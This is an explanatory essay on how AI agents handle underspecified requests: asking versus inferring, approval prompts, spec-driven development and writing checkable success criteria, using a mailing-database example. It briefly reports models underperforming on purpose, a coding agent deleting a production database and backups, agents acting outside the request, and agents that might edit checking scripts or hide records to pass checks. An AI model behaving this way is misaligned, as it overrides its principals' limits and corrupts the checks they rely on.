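# When an AI agent should ask rather than guess: explicit specification and inference in delegated tasks

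## What a request to an AI agent leaves open

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, such as email, files, databases or program code, whereas a chatbot only produces text. It works in a loop in which a language model proposes an action, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. The harness also supplies the tools, holds the permissions and lets the model contact the user. The person or organisation the agent acts for is called the principal.

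Delegating a task to an agent involves more than dividing up work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include a transfer of authority and responsibility, clear roles and boundaries, and clarity of intent. Economists have long studied one way delegation goes wrong, the principal-agent problem, in which the delegate pursues its own motives at the principal's expense. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, although they point to controlled experiments in which models underperformed on purpose. An agent with no hidden agenda can still do damage by acting on a reading of the request that the principal never had in mind.

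The principal has some influence over how often that happens. Stating more in advance takes time and never covers every case. Leaving more to the agent saves effort but allows it to act confidently on wrong guesses. An agent that keeps asking uses up the attention that delegation was supposed to free.

### What a brief contains

Suppose a marketing manager asks an agent with access to the company's systems to "remove inactive customers from the mailing database before Friday's campaign". A longtime colleague would probably know what she meant. The agent has only her request, whatever it can find in the systems, and general habits from its training.

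"Inactive" could mean no purchase in twelve months, no opened email in six, or a closed account. "Remove" could mean deleting the records, archiving them, or just leaving these people out of Friday's send. Companies also tend to keep several copies of such a database, including the live one, a test copy, and perhaps another inside the mailing tool. Archiving the wrong people in a test copy does little harm, but deleting them from the live database may also erase the record of who has opted out of marketing, so the next import would put those people back on the list. Tomašev and colleagues use the deletion of a database as an example of an irreversible task, which needs tighter control than drafting an email.

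*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names three things that an instruction about working computer systems can leave open: the action, the object and the environment. The list comes from an access-control model by NIST, the US standards agency, in which a system needs these facts before it can authorise anything. The mailing request leaves all three open. The environment is the easiest to forget, and it played a part in a 2026 incident that the paper describes. A coding agent at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on, was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system. The instruction didn't restrict the agent to that copy, and it deleted the company's production database together with backups.

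A fuller brief for the mailing task might read:

> Archive every customer in the live mailing database who has neither bought anything nor opened an email in the past twelve months. By Thursday at 18:00 none of them should be on Friday's recipient list, and everyone else should still be on it. Delete nothing, and leave the opt-out records alone. If more than 5,000 customers match, stop and ask me first.

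The second sentence gives the success criteria, the conditions that anyone can use to judge the finished work. Next come two limits and an escalation condition, which is a stated circumstance in which the agent must stop and pass the decision to a person. The brief leaves everything else unsaid, including whether a refunded purchase counts and how to treat an address that two customers share. Every brief leaves some things unsaid, however long it is.

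*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a full specification along similar lines, into a goal, a context (the inputs and particulars that the work needs) and constraints. It classifies information by role rather than location, so a constraint may appear in the request, in general guidance or in a tool's description. Constraints are worth separating from the goal because agents can finish the work without them. When Huang and colleagues left the constraints out of 48 tasks, agents finished about as many runs as before but broke the unstated constraints in nearly all of them. Since the agents had not been told about those constraints, the result measures the harm an omission does to the principal more than the agents' carelessness.

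People leave a good deal out of their requests. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They examined 203 cases in which a researcher reworded the first query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the first had lacked. These cases give an idea of what people leave out, but not how often they do so, because the selection favours first queries that fell short. Of the 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, a place or a population; 37% lacked the precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison.

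Some omissions are unavoidable because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people turn to such agents with questions they cannot easily answer, and may not know enough to phrase them exactly. Expertise causes omissions too. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where it means a wide gap in experience or rank that impedes communication. The senior person assumes knowledge that the junior one lacks and leaves too much out of the instruction. A manager who has used "inactive" in one sense for years may no longer notice that it has others.

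### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

A task is underspecified when the request and its context together do not settle which action the principal wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity because ambiguity is a property of language, while the same request can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. For example, the term "inactive customer" is clear if the agent can read a company handbook that defines it as a customer who has not made a purchase in twelve months.

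An agent can also act wrongly when the request is clear. She and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent proposes to send Daniel money instead. The agent chose the wrong tool, and the user had nothing to add to the request. In another of their examples, the user says only to "handle" a request, and the agent sets about paying overdue tickets, although "handle" could equally have meant rejecting the request or checking with the user. A more specific instruction or a question from the agent would have helped in this case.

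In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) sort gaps into three kinds. Their annotators planted several gaps in each programming or database task.

- Information is missing when the task requires a value that the specification does not contain. One task calls for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is.
- Information is ambiguous when it allows several valid readings. "Countries in the Middle East" takes in different countries depending on who is asking.
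- Information is contradictory when two statements cannot both hold. One request concerns schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The mailing request omits the period after which a customer counts as inactive, and "remove" is ambiguous. There would be a contradiction if company policy required staff to keep every customer record for seven years while the manager's ticket called for deletion. Of the 1,131 gaps in the benchmark, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous and 22% are contradictory. The designers controlled that mix, so it is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in ordinary work.

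The first two kinds are hard to tell apart, and usage varies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) reserves "underspecification" for missing information and treats requests with several valid readings separately. The distinction has some practical use because vague wording can mislead an agent more than missing information does. Pu and colleagues degraded task prompts in different ways and noticed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail outright might leave a gap that the agent could recognise.

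However, some requests still seem complete after a detail is removed. Without the age range, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users. Pu and colleagues filter such cases out of their benchmark because no agent could be expected to notice the omission. A manager who forgets to mention the opt-out records has written this kind of request.

Other gaps appear only once work has begun. Trinh and colleagues tested this on their database tasks by giving one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the task description and a way to ask questions but no access to the database. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the two conflicting statements often appear side by side in the text. For the mailing task, this suggests that careful rereading of the brief, by the manager or the agent, would be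 more likely to reveal conflicting instructions than the existence of two company databases with nearly the same name.

### Five ways to close a gap

The principal can state the missing detail beforehand, but this takes time and attention, some of it spent on cases that never arise. Alternatively, the agent can look the detail up in its environment. This spares the principal but uses computation, and the source may be out of date. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, gaps in the context raised average use from about 107,000 to 174,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, without improving success. Searching among candidate sources was one plausible cause of the increase.

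Inference, which means filling the gap from context, habit or general knowledge, takes almost no effort at the time. But a wrong guess causes problems later, and nobody may notice that the guess caused them. Asking brings in the person who knows, but Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks: it interrupts someone, it delays the work until the reply arrives, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. The third option is to act on a declared assumption ("I have taken inactive to mean no purchase in twelve months"). This keeps the work moving, but the principal has to read the declaration while there is still time to undo the result.

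Inference can be the right way to fill a gap in a request. Pu and colleagues label some of their gaps benign because agents reliably fill them and finish the task correctly. Asking about those would be a nuisance. Trinh and colleagues use the term "selective escalation" for the skill of recognising, in the middle of a task, that a gap can be closed only by someone else, not by exploration or inference. Agents can under-ask, by guessing when the task needed a question, or over-ask, by asking unnecessary questions. In tests, under-asking is widespread among current agents. Whether an agent should ask depends on the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision, leaving aside the burden of getting it.

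A sensible agent would probably combine these methods on the mailing task. It could search the handbook for a definition of "inactive" and infer that Friday means this Friday. It could archive instead of deleting, and tell the manager, who could then reverse that choice. If the search still left two live databases that the manager might mean, it would have to ask which one to use.

### Clarifying questions and approval prompts

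An agent may stop to consult a person either to ask what the principal wants (a clarifying question) or to request permission for one particular action (an approval prompt).

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats approval prompts and clarifying questions as separate events in its developer documentation. Both go through the same piece of code and pause the agent until the person answers. An approval prompt appears when the model tries to use a tool that no earlier rule or setting has allowed or blocked. The person can then allow the action, refuse it, change it, or save a rule that allows matching actions without a prompt in future. Because a rule in the harness triggers this prompt, it appears even if the model has not identified anything unclear in the request. A clarifying question appears only when the model identifies a gap and calls a special question tool, which presents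 up to four multiple-choice questions.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. If the agent finds several recent shirt orders, it has to ask which one the user means, because only the user can choose. If the price has gone up, the agent has only one way to complete the task, but it should get the user's approval before paying the higher price. If the larger size is out of stock, the agent should tell the user, who has to revise the goal.

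Clarifying questions fail mainly because agents don't ask them. Approval prompts appear reliably, but the people answering them may not read them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading. Plans may also be wrong more often. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people examine plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

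The two kinds of stop can't replace each other. Suppose the agent prepares to archive every customer with no purchase since last December, and the harness shows an approval prompt. The manager used "inactive" to mean customers who hadn't opened their emails, but the command looks reasonable, so she clicks "allow". She has authorised the action without noticing the misunderstanding. Conversely, an agent that has settled on the wrong database without registering any doubt won't ask about it, and a permission rule on the live system might be the only thing that stops it.

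### From LookOut to agents that work unattended

The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s, some researchers wanted software agents that would sense what a user was doing and act on it, while others thought the effort was better spent on interfaces that people could steer directly. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining the two approaches in mixed-initiative software, where both the program and its user can take the next step. The first fault it lists in existing agents is "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users". Its twelve principles include using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while taking into account the burden of bothering someone needlessly, and designing software to limit the harm from poor guesses.

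Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, tested them in LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct, depending on that probability and on the expected costs and benefits. If it could not determine a day and time, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz described this as a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. Users could set how high the probability had to be before the program asked or acted.

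A wrong guess by LookOut wasted a few seconds of its user's time and opened an unwanted window. Agents now work for far longer and with far wider powers. Anthropic describes leaving its models to run for hours on large tasks, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, covers agents for tasks that take days or weeks. The agents in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) have no fixed end. They stay inactive until an event starts them, such as a scheduled job or a signal from another program. They then work without direct supervision, save what they need for next time and become inactive again. Anthropic credits the recent return of such agents partly to models that more reliably understand what users intend and check in at the right times, though this is a vendor's judgement of its own products.

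LookOut made one guess about one message while its user sat at the screen. An agent that starts on the mailing database at two in the morning can base dozens of further steps on its reading of "inactive" before anyone looks. If it stops to ask, the question waits until the manager wakes up, which leaves less time before Friday.

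## Deciding how much to specify before the work starts

A manager who wants an agent to work overnight without stopping to ask questions can specify more details before she goes home. Whether that is worth her time depends on how often she will reuse the instruction and how much damage a wrong guess would do.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can set a rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Kaplow (1992) compared the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards, when they apply it to what someone did. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to study the matter and decide in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each person has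 to figure out what the standard requires before acting, and a court may have to do so again. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same situation recurs often. Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to follow it.

In the mailing task, "archive anyone who hasn't bought anything or opened an email in twelve months" is a rule, while "archive the people who have lost interest in us" is a standard that either the agent or the manager has to interpret on every run.

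Suppose the rule takes the manager 60 minutes to write, because she has to consult the sales team and check some records. Without it, the agent would ask her a question on every run, and each would take her five minutes to answer. She recovers the time spent writing the rule after 60 ÷ 5 = 12 runs. If the rule fits only 80% of cases and she still has to answer a question in the others, it saves an average of four minutes per run, and she needs 15 runs to recover the time.

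That second figure depends on the agent noticing when the rule doesn't fit. If it applies the rule anyway and each misapplication takes ten minutes to repair, the average saving falls to three minutes (5 − 0.2 × 10), so the manager needs 20 runs to recover her hour. If a repair takes 25 minutes, she never recovers it. The calculation also changes if the agent would have guessed instead of asking, since the rule then prevents the consequences of wrong guesses. Preventing the deletion of a live database could justify an hour of writing for a task that runs only once.

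Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from the timing. The twelve-month rule is simple, but it will archive some people it shouldn't, such as a wholesale buyer who orders every other year. Separate cut-offs for wholesale and seasonal customers would reduce such errors. Extra detail makes a rule harder to write and harder for people to apply. Software can apply a complicated cut-off with almost no effort, so with an agent a larger share of the effort goes into writing the rule.

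### Why no brief covers every case

Economists call an agreement a "complete contingent contract" if it fixes what the agent will receive for every possible action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that people can almost never write one, and that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. Their paper concerns reward functions, the scores that designers use to train a system, but most of their reasons also apply to a written brief. People fail to think of every circumstance, or decide that an unlikely one isn't worth writing a term for. They can't describe some conditions unambiguously, or can't check afterwards whether they held. They also leave terms open on purpose when they expect to know more later. The manager left a term open in this way when she told the agent to stop and ask if more than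 5,000 customers matched.

Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Between people, shared norms fill many of these gaps. The paper borrows an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase even if nobody had mentioned it, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she broke it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

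An agent built on a language model starts with more information than that robot had, because its training text contains a lot about vases and employers. It would probably walk around the vase too. But it has no job to lose, and it can't have learned from public text that this company counts a wholesale buyer as active for two years after an order. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought it hopeless to build a particular community's norms into a system, since norms vary so much with context. They proposed systems that can consult outside sources of norms, as people do. For the mailing agent, those sources might be the company handbook, old support tickets and the manager herself.

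Adding the details that are easiest to state can also backfire. The paper cites the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers according to test scores leads them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. An agent could similarly concentrate on the countable conditions in a brief and neglect the rest, though this is only an analogy between pay and instructions.

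### What research agents did with incomplete questions

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when the details are missing. The researchers in their study had tended to leave scope, technical terms or preferences about the answer out of their first queries, so the team removed the same things from questions in three existing benchmarks for research agents. A language model rewrote each question by removing its scope, replacing technical terms with generic words, removing its stated preferences, or making all the changes that applied. Two of the team checked the rewrites. In a separate test on the researchers' own queries, another model distinguished such rewrites from the human originals with 58% accuracy in one run and 54% in the other, slightly better than chance.

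Three agents answered the complete and incomplete versions of each question. Two were fairly small models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and the third was GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. Each could make up to 15 tool calls per question, and their instructions contained no warning that a question might be incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers against marking criteria for the complete question.

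Removing all the applicable details lowered average scores by 60–65% on one benchmark, 40–45% on another and 26–53% on the third. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also lowered scores significantly in most combinations of agent and benchmark. Missing preferences mattered less. Someone with ten minutes to specify a research question should therefore probably define its scope and exact terms before describing the desired format.

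The scores measure how closely a report matches what the user originally wanted, so a good answer to a broader question scores lower. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its report would still have looked sound to a reader who checked the references, because across the experiment the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as they did with the full questions. Some omissions didn't affect the score. For a question about methotrexate for "moderate-to-severe" eczema, the agent's answer got full marks with or without the severity, because it covered severe disease anyway.

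Wen and colleagues also classified how each agent reacted. The ranges below are for questions with all the applicable details removed, across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Declared an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

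When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 2% of runs on any benchmark. The agents supplied the missing scope largely from what they had learned in training. Fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. They also switched between aspects of the topic more often instead of narrowing the search.

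Declaring an assumption did not reliably help. In three of the four kinds of rewrite, runs in which the agent declared an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the severe gaps and miss the mild ones, which they can fill correctly by luck or habit. If so, agents declare assumptions in harder cases, and the declaration doesn't cause the loss. The experiment also offers little evidence about the newest agents. Two of its three models were small, GPT-5.4 is no longer current, and the team left out commercial research products that hide their search steps.

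### Requirements that models meet without being told

Some details don't need to be written down because the model will get them right anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checks measured how often the output met the stated and unstated requirements. Most outputs were single responses from language models, so the study shows what models infer from text but not what an agent could look up.

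In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, but on average, leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6%. Models guessed format requirements, such as opening with a summary, in about 71% of cases. They reliably guessed only 23% of conditional requirements, which apply in particular circumstances, such as a weather warning in travel advice. Developers had not been choosing well which requirements to state, since models met 65% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told.

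A model that guesses an unstated requirement correctly may stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably guess more requirements correctly. The instability is harder to dismiss, because a developer who relies on inference has to check the guesses again after each update, which takes time the shorter prompt was supposed to save.

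### Writing the specification first in software projects

In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a document describing what the software should do before the agent builds from it. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes three levels of commitment to the specification. A team may use it for just one task, keep it to guide later changes, or treat it as the main source and never edit the code by hand.

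Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and studied Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories. Agents drafted most of the specifications, while people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. The researchers did not time anyone, so the evidence on time and effort is self-reported. One group on Reddit reported that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. Several interviewees found the long agent-written documents tiring, and most people who used the tools but had not built one read specifications only in part or left the review to other agents. When nobody reads an assumption that an agent wrote into a specification, it is still a guess, even though it looks like an instruction.

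Most participants felt that the agents became more reliable, needing less rework and working longer without supervision, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. After months of use, one team on Reddit concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Most practitioners wrote specifications for large features and skipped them for small fixes and emergencies. Some decided based on how serious a failure would be. These habits fit the break-even calculation fairly well.

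Usage data also suggest that precise directions help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A model rated each user's expertise at the task, partly by how precise the directions were. Sessions rated novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. But the rating also considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so it may partly reflect how well the session was going, and it doesn't isolate the effect of precise directions.

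A more formal specification process adds more checks. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, followed nine features, or separate pieces of work, across seven of their own projects. A person had to approve each planning document before the next stage. The agents finished every planned task in five of the features. In the projects with surviving review reports, a reviewing agent's first review found defects serious enough to require a fix in 15 of 20 documents. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show whether the approvals were worth the trouble, but the review results suggest that first drafts of specifications need correction.

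The clearest benefit comes from a much smaller addition, a statement of what the agent is authorised to do and what is out of scope. Abdo and Brom describe a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks, in which the prompt either did or didn't end with such a statement. The agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The pilot tested only Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, but a statement of scope takes minutes to write, and the same wording may work for many tasks.

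General background about a project seems to help less. Many teams keep a standing instruction file that coding agents read at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with no file, with a generated file and with a file written by the project's developers, and found no consistent gain in success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the added running cost of such files at roughly 20%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs with two agents. The agents failed because they designed features badly or connected the code wrongly, and the file contained nothing that would have helped. An agent can often learn how a project is organised by looking, but it has more difficulty learning what its principal considers out of bounds.

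### The case against specifying more

People often learn what they want by seeing a result. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study kept revising their specifications as the software took shape, and some with only a vague idea built a prototype first. A long brief written that early commits the principal to decisions she isn't ready to make. But writing a specification can also show people what they want. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the developer putting the goal into words, whether or not the agent needs the document. They propose testing this by having some people write a specification that the agent never receives.

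For the mailing task, the manager could first ask the agent to list the customers it would archive. If she found her best wholesale buyer on the list, she would probably learn more from that than from another half-hour of drafting, and making the list changes nothing in the database. A trial like this can replace some specification when it takes little effort and can be undone, but an email sent to 5,000 people by mistake can't be undone.

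Another drawback of long lists of instructions is that models follow them less well. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models met requirements 98.7% of the time when a prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85%, and a smaller model's to just under 80%. Abdo and Brom cite a benchmark of newer agents, called ANCHOR, on which the best system met 70.1% of individual constraints but satisfied every scored item in only 19% of tasks.

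A writer can choose which requirements to state. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that tried different subsets of requirements and kept the one with the best compliance across all requirements, including those left unstated. It raised compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by over 40%. Such a search needs an automatic check for every requirement, which makes sense for a prompt that will run thousands of times. For a single brief, the manager has to rely on judgement, and the results on conditional requirements suggest keeping the unusual cases and cutting the advice about format.

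Rules also go out of date. An earlier survey by Treude and Baltes, cited in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instructions that had become wrong. They ran two models on 22 repair tasks with the instruction outdated, corrected or deleted, for a total of 732 runs. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls with an outdated test command than with the right one, an increase of a third. The team detected no extra effort in the other cases. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the error would still be there in the next session.

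An outdated command produces an error that the agent can work around, but an outdated preference produces no error. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 40 projects whose instruction files prescribed conventions that the code no longer followed, and two agents obeyed the file in about 90% of choices. A similar experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, which Mehtiyev and colleagues summarise, shows that a bad rule can be worse than no rule. Agents always made the better choice when the written standard was sound, did so in a third of cases without a standard, and never did so when the standard recommended the worse practice.

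Some of this is easy to prevent. In the 40 projects, adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation when they disagreed led the agents to follow the code in nine choices out of ten. Writers can also leave out details that change quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that 75% of the specifications containing implementation detail named particular functions, files, software versions or similar items, which can change while the purpose of the software stays the same. Writers can also archive a brief for a single task when the task is finished.

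Someone has to check a rule that stays in use, and the calculation should include that time. If the manager spends 20 minutes reviewing her twelve-month rule after every ten runs, the review adds two minutes per run. When the rule fits 80% of cases, this reduces the time saved from four minutes per run to two and moves the break-even point from 15 runs to 30. She would recover her hour in about seven months if the clean-up were weekly, but a quarterly clean-up would take seven and a half years, so she would do better to answer the question each time.

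## Writing success criteria

The marketing manager wants Friday's campaign to reach people who still care about the company, but nobody can check by Thursday evening who still cares. So her success criteria have to be conditions that people can check by then and that are reasonably good proxies for what she wants.

### From a wish to a check

Her fuller brief already states the outcome as a fact about the system instead of a list of steps: by Thursday at 18:00, no inactive customer is on Friday's recipient list. To test this, a colleague or a script compares the list in the mailing tool with the purchase and email records, and should find no inactive customer. The list has to come from the mailing tool because the agent's summary could repeat its mistake.

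An empty recipient list would pass that test, so the brief also requires that everyone else stay on the list. The brief's limits on what the agent may change need a test too. If she copies the database before the agent starts, she can require that every customer number in the copy still exist afterwards, in either the live or the archived records, and that every opt-out still apply.

Then she rules out shortcuts. The agent could use a filter to hide inactive customers from Friday's list instead of archiving them. It could also change purchase dates or edit the checking script. She won't think of every shortcut, but making the purchase records and the script read-only prevents several.

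Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives two properties for judging conditions like these. A sound condition never rejects correct work, and a complete one rejects all incorrect work. Requiring the database to hold exactly 40,000 customers afterwards would be unsound, because the condition would fail if someone signed up on Wednesday. Without the second condition, the manager's criteria would be incomplete. Experts also overlook incompleteness. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice, so an empty result always satisfied it.

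One way to measure completeness is to introduce various errors into a correct result and count how many of the flawed versions the condition rejects. The manager could add one inactive customer to a correct list, or drop one active one, and see whether her script rejects the altered list.

An agent can draft the checks, but its drafts need review. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from specifications, and none wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. Keeping the drafting separate from the work probably helps. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, a separate agent writes the acceptance criteria from the requirements before any game is built, so it can't fit them to an existing game.

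Checks should also test the finished product where possible. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) describes a card game whose source code earned full credit for a rule about deck size, but when testers played it, players got a reward without losing the card they were supposed to lose. All this takes time, so it suits tasks that recur or could do serious damage.

### Splitting a task until its parts can be checked

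In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, complex or expensive to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof. Some parts may go to people, because they need human judgement or because no agent is reliable enough.

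Besides inputs and outputs, the final specification has to define roles, limits on resources, how often the agent reports progress, and what proof of ability it must offer. The delegator also decides how much freedom the agent has. The agent may have to follow a strict specification for a narrow task, or it may have authority to break down the objective and pursue its own goals within it.

The instruction "Archive the people who have lost interest in us" can't be precisely verified. The manager could split it into three parts: she decides what counts as lost interest, the agent lists the customers who match, and the agent archives those on the approved list. A script can check the second and third parts, but the first is up to her because it is a matter of preference.

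Tomašev and colleagues list several ways to verify a result. The delegator can inspect it directly, hire an independent auditor, ask for a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly, or have several agents judge it and accept the majority verdict. They concede that people may still disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide, and that some errors surface long after everyone has accepted the result. For these cases they propose a dispute procedure, with money held back until the period for challenges ends. They accept that short, routine, low-stakes tasks don't justify these measures.

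The proposal includes no experiments to show that it works. One weakness is that every part of a task can pass its check while the whole task fails. For example, one agent might archive the right customers while another builds Friday's recipient list from last week's export. Both would pass their own checks, but the inactive customers would still get the email. Someone therefore also has to check the final list.

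### Using examples to find out what the user wants

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes TiCoder, a system that asks users to judge examples instead of writing rules. In the paper's running example, a user asks for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't specify how many sequences there may be.

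TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. It runs the tests on the programs and shows the user one test, such as whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. The user answers "yes" or "no", or "undefined" if the function was never meant to handle that input. After a "no", TiCoder discards every program that accepts "aa_bb_cc". After a few rounds, the user has a shorter list of programs and a set of approved tests that can check later changes.

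Some tests are more useful to ask about than others. The version of TiCoder described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) groups programs by whether they pass or fail a test, then scores the test by dividing the number in the smaller group by the number in the larger. If ten programs split five and five, the score is 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A split of nine to one scores 0.11. If all ten behave alike, the score is 0 and asking the user about that test is pointless.

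The 2022 experiments used simulated users, who answered from a reference solution and never made mistakes. With OpenAI's Codex model, asking one question raised the share of correct first suggestions by 22 percentage points on one set of problems and 25 on another. Asking five raised it by 38 and 54 points. Current models get far more of these small problems right at the first attempt, so asking questions can improve their results less.

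Fakhoury and colleagues then tested TiCoder on 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. Each had to decide which of several AI-written programs, if any, was correct. They judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% when they first marked two proposed tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they judged correctly 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than without TiCoder. Both versions reduced participants' reported mental effort, and neither took significantly longer than working without help.

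One task shows why supplying the answer was harder than checking a proposed one. The function had to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to write the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught the error if TiCoder had proposed 3. A wrong reply also makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The researchers consider it essential to let people skip the question.

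The mailing agent could use the same method with real customers. It might show the manager a customer who last bought something fourteen months ago but opened an email last week, and ask whether to archive her. If the manager says yes, that fits the criterion "no purchase in twelve months" but rules out the reading that also requires unopened emails.

Lahiri's 2026 article places such examples at the light end of a range. Next come conditions that a program checks every time it runs, then logical specifications that software can prove hold for every possible input. For instance, "remove duplicates" could turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. One approved example shows which result the user wants, and a general condition extends the answer to all lists. But Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so stronger methods of proof don't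 remove the need to ask the user. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) leaves open whether a few targeted questions work better than having the user approve every test.

### Meeting the criterion and missing the purpose

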